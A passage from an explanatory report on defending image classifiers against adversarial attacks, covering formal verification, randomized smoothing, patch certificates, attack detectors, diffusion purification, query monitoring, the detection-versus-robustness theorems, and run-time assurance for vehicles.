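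| Layer | Neuron | Equals | True range | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 2a − b | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| 1 | v | a − b | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | s = u − v | a | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | t = u − 2v | b | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 2s − t | 2a − b | 1.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 3.0 |

The lower limit for s combines the smallest u with the largest v. But u is smallest when a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, and v is largest when a is 1.1 and b is 0.4, so the two cannot occur together. The ReLU after t narrows the range a little by raising the lower limit from −0.2 to 0. But the last neuron still ends up with a range more than five times as wide as u's, even though it computes the same quantity.

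Suppose a positive final score means "pedestrian" and no allowed change to the input can bring the score below 1.2. The model is safe on this input, but if the calculated range includes negative values, the method cannot issue a certificate. Any certificate it does issue is valid, because the true range always lies inside the calculated one.

Modern verifiers reduce the slack in two ways, and the best programs now combine both. The first is to bound each neuron with a linear formula in the original inputs instead of a pair of numbers, which would give the exact answer in the example above. The formula is only approximate where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, so the second is to split the problem into those two cases and bound each separately. With enough splitting, the answer becomes exact.

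Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this has often reduced accuracy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) outperformed an earlier method of this kind with the same small network architecture. They attributed the result to the earlier method's training, which had pushed many of its network's weights to zero.

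### What verifiers can handle now

The organizers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, run every team's verifier on the same problems and equally expensive hardware. The main track had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 11 teams and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

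The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and classifies full-size photographs. The winner solved all 18 of its problems, but some of these let the attacker change only a single pixel, and the 18 together had a time limit of six hours. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 problems in which the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255. A second program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed that set, had left out the problems for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that wrongly reported every problem as safe would probably go undetected. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

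Two of the problem sets come close to what a vehicle needs. One used a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on 52-by-52-pixel images, and the winner proved 66 of its 72 problems. The other used three networks that recognize traffic signs, with attack budgets of 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel. No program proved any of its 45 problems, but the winner found counterexamples for 36, so most of the failures were due to the networks rather than the verifiers. The best of these networks classified 96.45% of unaltered German signs correctly.

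Verifiers are programs, so a bug can turn a "proof" into a false assurance. In their competition, Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 verifiers lost points for incorrect results, including the winner (once) and NeuralSAT (94 times). A set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples now tests for such bugs, and the organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even then, a smaller gap would remain because verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. If an answer is very close to the boundary, the network's actual output can differ from the proven result.

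### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids reasoning about the inside of the network. Cohen and colleagues add random noise to an image, repeat this many times, classify every noisy copy and return the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network assigns the winning class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change with an L2 size below this radius can alter the result of the vote:

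radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud, and succeeds once half of it crosses the boundary into another class. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a given starting share of votes, the correct class loses votes fastest when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side, such a boundary lies 0.64 from the centre. A change of 0.40 leaves the correct class with 68% of the votes, and a change of 0.64 leaves it with exactly half. The proof does not depend on the network's design, so it applies to networks of any size.

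Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.87, and the radius drops from 0.64 to about 0.56. Larger radii need far more copies, and certifying a radius of 4σ at the same confidence takes about 100,000, even if all of them agree. Each certificate is therefore a proof with a small, known chance of error, which was at most 0.1% in these experiments.

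Classifying the noisy copies also takes time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, more than four times the time between frames of a camera running at 30 frames a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network and certifies almost ten times faster, which would cut 110 seconds to about 11.

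The smoothed classifier can also leave a moving vehicle without an answer, because it abstains when the vote is too close to call. It abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force abstentions even with a change inside the certified radius, which cannot make the answer wrong but can bring the vote close to a tie.

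### Certificates against stickers

None of the methods described so far deals well with a sticker on a road sign. If the sign fills a colour image 128 pixels square, and a sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels changes each colour value there by half the possible range, the L2 size of the change is about 17. The L2 certificates described in this section cover changes of at most 3. However, a sticker attack has the weakness that it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

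PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, makes use of this by covering parts of the image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, apply it to German road signs. They allow the attacker one square patch with any content, anywhere in the image, covering 2.4% of the pixels. The defence has 36 square masks in a six-by-six grid, large enough and close enough together that any such patch lies entirely under at least one of them. It then works in two rounds:

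1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every other mask to it in turn. If the minority answer never changes, return it. If every minority answer changes at some point, return the majority answer.

The defence certifies an image if the classifier labels the unpatched version correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it completely and makes the image identical to the original under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly whichever second mask the defence adds. If another first mask produces a wrong answer, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct answer. The defence therefore returns the correct answer whether a majority or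 a minority of the first masks produce it.

With an ordinary ResNet-50 network, the defence certified only 4.8% of the signs. A speed limit sign depends on a few digits in the middle, and a mask big enough to hide a sticker there also hides the digits. In a smaller network, a mask at the edge caused errors on about 3% of images, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the sample. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with pairs of these masks, concentrating on the centre. This raised certified accuracy for the ResNet-50 to 60.0% and lowered the defended model's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 93.7%.

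The team also placed real adversarial patches on the images. The defence got 85.7% of the images right with the retrained network and 74.6% with the ordinary one. These patches were designed to fool the undefended network, so accuracy may be lower than 85.7% against an attacker who knows the defence. The proven accuracy of 60.0% holds for any patch of that size in a digital image. The team used a sample of 2,000 images and trained each network only once.

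On ImageNet, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images that need several labels, as street scenes usually do.

These certificates apply to clean images, but a car has no way to check whether the image from its camera is clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that this limits the guarantees the defence can give in service. There is no correct label to compare with, so the natural check is whether all the masked images get the same answer as the unmasked one. If a patch has fooled the classifier, the mask that hides the patch produces a different answer and the check fails. The defence may still recover the correct label, but it cannot certify it, so the operator has no guarantee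 during such an attack.

MRCert uses up to four masks at once to work out whether an image contains a patch and to certify the recovered label. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs with a patch 16 pixels wide is 35.1%, compared with zero for PatchCURE, an earlier defence from PatchCleanser's developers. The extra masks require more computation, because a grid of 36 masks has 66,711 combinations of up to four, compared with 666 of up to two.

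### What the figures add up to

Another family of methods produces certificates with almost no extra computation. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its score can change for each unit of L2 change in the input. Dividing the score by this constant gives a safe radius, just as dividing by the length of the weight vector does for a linear classifier. For an ordinary deep network, the constant is so hard to estimate accurately that the radius is useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks from layers that can rotate and shift their inputs but never stretch them, which keeps the constant at 1. The largest of these networks had two billion parameters, and accuracy was still rising with size.

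The table sets these results beside the others. Each certified accuracy applies only to the change named in its row.

| Test | Allowed change | Source | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Work to certify one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 2/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% | Up to 1,000 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 57.19% | 35.49% | Up to 1,000 seconds |
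| CIFAR-10 | L2 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% | One pass |
| ImageNet | L2 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% | One pass |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% | One pass |
| ImageNet | L2 1 | Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% | About 100,000 passes |
| Road signs | Patch, 2.4% of pixels | Saxena and colleagues | 93.7% | 60.0% | 666 passes |

The second row can be compared directly with adversarial training, because the leading network on RobustBench was tested with the same budget of 8/255. That network has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The provable network scores 36 points lower on clean images and 38 points lower under attack. Verifier timeouts explain little of this gap, since only 1.34% of the images in that row were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. Most of it comes from training the network to be provable. The resulting classifier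 misreads 43% of unaltered images, which makes it useless in a vehicle.

At an L2 radius of 1, the smoothed classifier from 2019 still certifies far more ImageNet photographs than the best Lipschitz network of 2026. But the Lipschitz network needs only one pass and its certificates aren't subject to sampling error, so the choice depends on how much time the system has.

### Whether a certificate means security

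Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the mathematics of certification but dispute how people interpret it. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, not that the answer is right. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would give it a certified radius of 0.34 on every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for its wrong label.

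Certified accuracy avoids this objection because it counts only images that the model classifies correctly. Testers can measure it in the laboratory, where they know the labels. In service nobody knows the correct label for a new image, so a certificate shows only that the model's prediction is stable. Most certificates are also local, so each one covers only the neighbourhood of a single input. Testers can use a test set to estimate how often new images will receive a certificate, but they cannot guarantee that any particular image will.

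The budgets are small as well. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over a colour photograph 224 pixels square, is about two thirds of one brightness level per value. Cullen and colleagues note that certified regions are often too small to rule out changes that people cannot see. Budgets can also be small under more realistic measures. One set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 describes movements of a robot's camera instead of changes to pixels. The best programs proved 93 of its 100 problems, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

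An attacker also doesn't have to keep changes small by the distance measure the certificate uses. An L2 certificate guarantees only a much smaller radius under L-infinity, and it gives little protection against rotation, which changes almost every pixel in an image. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who can see them, by showing where a search would fail, and they recommend restricting access to certificates.

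Their most serious criticism is that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other protections, turning certificates into "security theater". They concede that a certificate can improve security without making a system fully secure. They support their prediction about users by comparing certificates to privacy guarantees that became advertising, but they give no cases of engineers who came to harm by relying on a certificate. Their concern is a good reason to state the budget and the measure when quoting a certified accuracy, but it does not make the proofs less useful to people who understand them.

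*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes the best case for the other side, defending small, norm-bounded budgets as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. It doesn't expect attackers to stay within the budget, but argues that a model that fails even there can't be considered safe against larger changes. The paper also argues that certificates end the cycle of broken defences, and that accuracy, robustness and provability may not fundamentally conflict. Hu and colleagues' finding that accuracy grows with size gives the last point some support, though the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show that much progress is still needed.

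The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. If certification is a minimum requirement, the useful result is a failure to meet it, and Cullen and colleagues likewise write that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. However, as the small network above showed, loose bounds can prevent a model from being certified even when it is safe on the input in question. A counterexample from an exact verifier is much stronger evidence of a fault than a missing certificate.

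Several of the objections are weaker when a model has only a few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of flight situations rather than the surroundings of single points, and they state the correct behaviour, so a network cannot pass by being consistently wrong. Another set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 requires a safety property to hold everywhere in the state space of a controller with two to six variables, and three programs settled all 12. No engineer can write a comparable rule for every image that contains a pedestrian. A proof about a controller also assumes that the controller's inputs are accurate. If an attacker fools the camera that measures the distance to another vehicle, the controller will respond as it should to the false distance rather than the real one.

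## Detecting attacks and responding to them

Hardened models still fail on some attacked images, and most certificates cover only small changes, so a third group of defenders tries to detect attacks in time to respond. Their basic tool is the input detector, which checks each input, or the model's internal signals, for signs of attack.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, set out much of the case for detection. A detector leaves the model unchanged, so an operator can add one to a system already in service without altering the model's answers on inputs that raise no alarm. The operator can also update the defence quickly by moving a threshold or adding a second detector, without retraining the network.

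Detection also lets the operator learn from attacks that fail. When a hardened model resists an attack, it returns an ordinary answer, which gives the security team nothing to investigate. A malware author needs only one file that the classifier accepts, and an attacker who keeps trying will occasionally beat even a strong defence. But if this takes hundreds of attempts, an operator who notices the failures can block the account before one succeeds. Security teams already protect networks this way, by watching for alerts, investigating them, shutting out intruders and repairing the weaknesses they find.

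### Looking for unusual inputs

Many detectors apply a statistical test to the network's features, the numbers that its later layers compute from an image. A typical version works like this:

1. Run ordinary training images through the network and record their features.
2. For each class, calculate the average of each feature and how much it usually varies.
3. For a new image, measure how far its features lie from the averages of the class that the model chose, in units of the usual variation.
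4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, set so that only a small share of ordinary images would exceed it.

Suppose two features of stop signs average 4.0 and 1.0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. A new image that the model labels "stop sign" has features of 4.5 and 1.8. The first is one standard deviation from its average and the second is four, so the combined distance is √(1 + 16), or about 4.1. If the features vary independently along bell curves, 99% of ordinary stop signs lie within a distance of 3.0, so the detector raises an alarm because this image lies beyond it.

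Out-of-distribution detectors use the same idea to flag any input unlike the training data, whether or not an attacker made it. Snow on a sign can trigger an alarm, which is useful because the model may well misread the sign, but it is poor evidence of an attack. These detectors also miss attacks that make the features look ordinary, like the altered detergent bottle in Biggio and Roli's robot experiment.

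### Comparing answers before and after a change

Feature squeezing relies on the fragility of many attacks. If an attacker has tuned thousands of pixels to produce a wrong answer, a slight simplification of the image may undo the effect, while an ordinary photograph should keep its label. Xu and colleagues' detector for CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the probability it gives each class.
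2. Make three simplified copies. One has 32 levels of each colour instead of 256, one replaces each pixel with the median of a two-by-two window, and one averages similar patches from different parts of the image.
3. Run the model on each copy, and add up the differences between its probabilities and the original ones. This score runs from 0, for identical answers, to 2.
4. Take the highest of the three scores and raise an alarm if it exceeds 1.14.

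If the model gives "truck" 0.90 and "car" 0.10 on the original image but 0.25 and 0.75 on a smoothed copy, the score is 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30, which triggers the alarm. If the smoothed copy gave 0.80 and 0.20 instead, the score would be only 0.20. The defender sets the threshold using ordinary images and needs no examples of attacks. Each prediction takes four runs of the model instead of one.

With thresholds chosen to keep false alarms below 5%, the method detected 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from several versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, but only 21% of images from the much simpler fast gradient sign method. The median filter alone caught 84% overall, so the two other copies added less than one percentage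 point.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes how an attacker who knows about the squeezing can build images for which the model gives the same wrong answer before and after it.

### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove the attack from every input, without first deciding whether there is one. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Image generators work this way from pure noise, but DiffPure starts from a lightly noised copy of the input:

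1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (none) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random noise: noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in small steps until the level is back to 0.
4. Pass the result to the ordinary classifier.

*LightPure* (2024) puts the useful range of noise at 7.5% to 15% of the full process. With a common noise schedule and t* = 0.1, √α is 0.95 and √(1 − α) is 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attack with the usual budget of 8/255 changes each pixel by at most 0.06, about a fifth of the typical noise. The noise hides much of the attack's fine pattern but leaves large shapes visible, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail around them.

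There must be enough noise to disrupt the attack, but not so much that it removes the subject of the image. In a test on whether people in photographs were smiling, with an attack budget of 16/255, raising t*, which sets the amount of noise, from 0.4 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 55.7% to 59.1% but reduced clean accuracy from 89.8% to 87.6%.

Nie and colleagues also prove two theorems about the process, but neither guarantees a correct answer. The first shows that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but not how quickly. The second gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This bound equals the size of the attack when t* is 0 and grows as t* increases, so it explains why too much noise is harmful but not why some noise helps.

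The evidence for DiffPure is therefore experimental. Against AutoAttack, it beat the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks of the time by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. It works with an existing classifier, and because it is not trained on a particular attack, supporters expect it to handle new kinds. However, its measured robustness depends heavily on the test, and attacks that account for the purifier succeed more often than attacks on the classifier alone.

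Purification is also slow. Nie and colleagues removed noise in steps of 0.001, so returning from t* = 0.1 takes 100 runs of a large network for each image. They tested on only 512 images per data set because attacking the full system took so much computation. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls the repeated denoising a critical bottleneck, and LightPure attempts real-time purification on phones. For voices, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) changes the noise itself by training a network to choose noise that helps the task, which makes denoising optional.

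### Watching for runs of similar queries

A black-box attacker who searches for an adversarial example usually sends the model many slightly different versions of one image. Each may look harmless, but the series does not. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) pointed out that a cloud service could monitor its queries for such patterns, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) turned the idea into a defence. In outline, it works as follows:

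1. A small network converts each query into a short list of numbers, trained so that similar images get similar numbers.
2. The service stores these lists in a buffer for each user.
3. Once the buffer holds k queries, the service compares each new query with its k closest predecessors and raises an alarm if they are too similar on average.
4. After an alarm, the service empties the buffer and starts again.

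*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) notes that this allows at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries. With k = 50, a 1,000-query attack can set off up to 19 alarms, and the operator needs only one to suspend the account. The same approach can catch people who query a model to copy it, according to the review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019).

Ordinary users also send similar images, so checking for similarity alone causes false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also checks how the model's class probabilities change over the series of queries, because an attacker's queries shift them in a characteristic way. On a mixture of harmless and malicious queries, the combined method detected every attack with a 6% false-alarm rate, while an earlier leading method detected 97% of attacks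 with a 42% false-alarm rate.

Query monitoring suits online services much better than vehicles. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a monitor would flag normal driving as an attack. An attacker can also search for a working attack in private, on a substitute model or a car of the same make, and show the target only the finished sticker.

### What follows an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a useful response. The simplest response is to reject the input. A face-recognition gate can stay shut and prompt the visitor to try again, and an online service can return no answer. Another response is to ask a person. This works for a medical scan that can wait an hour for a radiologist, but a driver may not have time to understand the alarm, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres a second. The system can also fall back on simpler, safer behaviour. Xu and colleagues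 give the example of a drone that returns to its base when it detects an attack.

Looking again is a further option for machines that can move. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, developed a system, REIN-EAD, that chooses new camera positions to see past an adversarial patch. A patch that fools the model from the front may fail from the side, where the camera sees it at an angle and sees more of the object around it. The system has two networks and repeats this cycle:

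1. The perception network combines the current view with a running summary of earlier views, then updates the summary and predicts what the object is.
2. The policy network uses the summary to choose the next camera movement.
3. The camera moves and supplies a new view.

The policy network learns by trial and error. Training rewards movements that make the prediction more accurate and less uncertain over several steps. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. A movement that changes a two-way prediction from 60/40 to 95/5 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.20. Rewarding certainty alone would be dangerous because a patch can make a model confidently wrong, so training also uses the correct label. An earlier version planned only one step ahead and often returned to viewpoints it had already tried.

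Yang and colleagues report that REIN-EAD reduced the success rate of attacks by 95% across tasks that included face recognition and object detection for driving. A reduction of that size would lower a success rate of 80% to 4%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same or improved, because extra views also help with ordinary objects. The system moves routinely to get these views, but a machine with a separate detector could make the same movements in response to an alarm.

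A warehouse robot can circle a suspicious object, but a car must stay on the road and gets most of its new views by driving closer. Attackers can prepare for these changes in view. Yang and colleagues' own formula for a patch attack maximizes the model's average error over many camera positions.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise frequent false alarms on video. If a camera supplies 10 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. At the 5% rate that Xu and colleagues allowed, it would raise one every two seconds. To have just one false alarm in 100 hours of driving, the detector could wrongly flag only one frame in 3.6 million.

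When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose attackers have altered one frame in 100,000, and the detector catches 85% of altered frames and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In ten million frames, or about 278 hours at ten frames per second, it would catch 85 of the 100 altered frames and raise almost 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real, so it would be dangerous for a driver or a braking system to react to all of them.

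The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row before responding. If errors on successive frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million frames, or every 28 hours. The true interval would be shorter, because whatever makes one frame look odd, such as glare, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Waiting also delays the response to a real attack.

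The same detector may be acceptable elsewhere. At a 1% false alarm rate, a hospital that analyses 200 scans a day would get about two false alarms, which a radiologist could check. Much of the disagreement about whether detection is practical comes from people having different systems in mind.

False alarms also qualify the claim that detection does not reduce accuracy. If the system rejects every flagged image, a 5% false-alarm rate lowers clean accuracy by up to five percentage points. In Bunzel's comparison of identical designs, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered it by 7.92 points on average. Detection keeps its advantage only if the response to an alarm loses little accuracy, as when the system rechecks the image and usually confirms its first answer.

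### Is detecting easier than resisting?

Detecting an attack may not be much easier than classifying the attacked input correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that works against attacks of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks half that size.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects:

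1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, w, but w is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. The detector must reject any such image or label it correctly, and since it accepted w, the label is correct. The new classifier is right in both cases, so it is robust at distance ε/2.

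The same reasoning applies to codes that protect messages against transmission errors, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The new classifier is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 2/255 allows five settings for each, so a complete search would cover 5^3,072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. But building the classifier takes no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that the need for data has been the main obstacle to robust classifiers. Nobody knew how to make a classifier much more robust, even with unlimited computing time for each prediction. By this argument, a very strong claim for a detector deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim for a classifier.

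Tramèr checked 14 published detectors by working out how robust a classifier their claimed results implied. For 12 of them, including feature squeezing, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that existed. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy for another detector at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best real one reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

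Progress since 2022 has not removed the discrepancy. In 2018, Lee and colleagues claimed at least 81% robust accuracy for their detector at an L-infinity distance of 20/255, which implies that a classifier can reach 81% at 10/255. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench reaches only 73.71%, even at the smaller distance of 8/255.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input for which some image within ε/2 gets a different label. If an attacker moves an image x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result, the point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is robust around x, and it gives the attacked image the same label because the detector accepted that image. The attacked image is therefore labeled correctly too.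 This detector accepts a clean image and labels it correctly only if the classifier is robust around that image, so the detector's clean accuracy is no better than the classifier's robust accuracy.

Results for certified defences closely match the theory. One certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that distance, 8/255. The detector is fast enough to run, unlike the slow constructions in the proofs.

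### Detection and mitigation in cryptographic terms

Tramèr's theorem applies to attackers who can only make changes within a set distance. Gluch and Goldwasser removed that limit in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (April 2025) and treated the problem as an exchange between two parties. The defender trains a model and publishes it, the attacker studies it and sends back a batch of inputs of any kind, and the defender responds. Both have limited computing time, and the attacker sees fewer training samples than the defender used.

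In "defence by detection", the defender only marks each batch of inputs as suspicious or not. The defence succeeds if it rarely flags ordinary inputs but flags any batch from an attacker unless the published model is right on nearly all of it. In "defence by mitigation", the defender also returns its own answers, which may come from fresh computation or fresh data, and it succeeds if these answers are right or it flags the batch. Mitigation in this sense includes purification and other ways of computing a better answer, but the defender may also flag an input and give no useful answer.

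Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A defender who can detect attacks can also mitigate them by returning the published model's answers together with the flag. Conversely, a defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by comparing its own answers with the published model's and flagging the batch if many differ. This works because each input has only one correct label, so when the defender's answers are right, a disagreement means the published model is wrong. Neither conversion needs the enormous search in Tramèr's proof.

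The comparison fails for generative models, which produce text or images, because many different outputs can be correct. Two good summaries of a document rarely match word for word, so a detector that flagged differences would flag nearly everything. Gluch and Goldwasser also construct a generative task for which attacks can be mitigated but not detected.

Each question in this task has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K samples can answer questions only up to a level that depends on K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the model fails. Encryption hides the level of some questions, so no detector can tell the attacker's question from an ordinary one. But a defender who collects about √K more samples (on the order of 100 for K = 10,000) can learn enough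 to answer it. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools are secure, including encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. A July 2025 version added a second task in which the scarce resource is running time instead of samples.

A later version changed the main claims. It distinguishes an "adversarial defence", which fixes its model and its rule for flagging inputs before any input arrives, from an "active" one, which continues to compute after receiving the input. Its central result for classification replaces the equivalence between detection and mitigation with two possible outcomes. If the stronger side has a quadratic advantage in resources (10,000 units against 100, for example), every learnable task has either an adversarial defence or a "transferable attack", a source of natural-looking inputs that fools every defender of limited size.

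For generation, the new version describes a task on which an attacker can beat any defence fixed in advance, provided the published model takes little enough computation to run. An active defence succeeds on the same task by using roughly the square root of its training computation on the input. The separation is therefore now between preparing a defence in advance and computing one when the input arrives, rather than between detection and mitigation. This weakens Tramèr's argument that extra computation at prediction time is unlikely to add much robustness, though only for an artificial generative task. Evidence from real language models is less encouraging. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that the benefit of longer reasoning fades when attackers have access to the model's gradients.

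### What the theorems leave open

The largest gap between Tramèr's theorem and practice is speed. A detector that runs in milliseconds may imply only a classifier that would take longer than the age of the universe to run, so detection could still be much easier for a system that must respond immediately. The theorem also allows a real gain in range, because a detector can cover perturbations twice as large as a classifier can.

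The theorem does not cover stickers, because its proof adds two distances together and patches don't add up in this way. Suppose the attacker may place one patch anywhere on a road sign. If the attacker puts a patch on the left and the search then tries a patch on the right, the result differs from the clean sign by two patches, but the detector was only required to handle one. Detecting stickers may therefore be easier than correctly classifying signs that have them. The theorem also does not cover query monitors, because they judge a series of inputs and the proof applies to one input at a time.

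The theorems also don't rule out detectors for particular known attacks. A detector that catches 85% of the attacks in circulation is useful against people who copy those attacks, just as antivirus software is against old viruses. Its developers are mistaken only if they present that figure as protection against every attack within the same distance.

Gluch and Goldwasser's equivalence helps a vehicle less than its name suggests, because converting a detector into a "mitigation" defence adds no new correct answers. The defender returns the published model's labels and flags the batch when they may be wrong. An online service can then refuse to answer, but a car that receives a flag instead of a reliable label is still moving, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do next.

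## Keeping the system safe when the model is fooled

Safety engineers start by assuming that something will eventually fool the model, and they design the rest of the system so that a wrong answer alone cannot cause an accident. Their main tool is run-time assurance, in which a small, thoroughly tested component checks each command before the machine carries it out and overrides any that would be dangerous.

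*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 was saved in May 2016 after its student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a ground-collision system new to these jets, calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system did this without any information about why the pilot had stopped flying properly, so it could also have recovered a jet flown by a neural network that an attacker had fooled.

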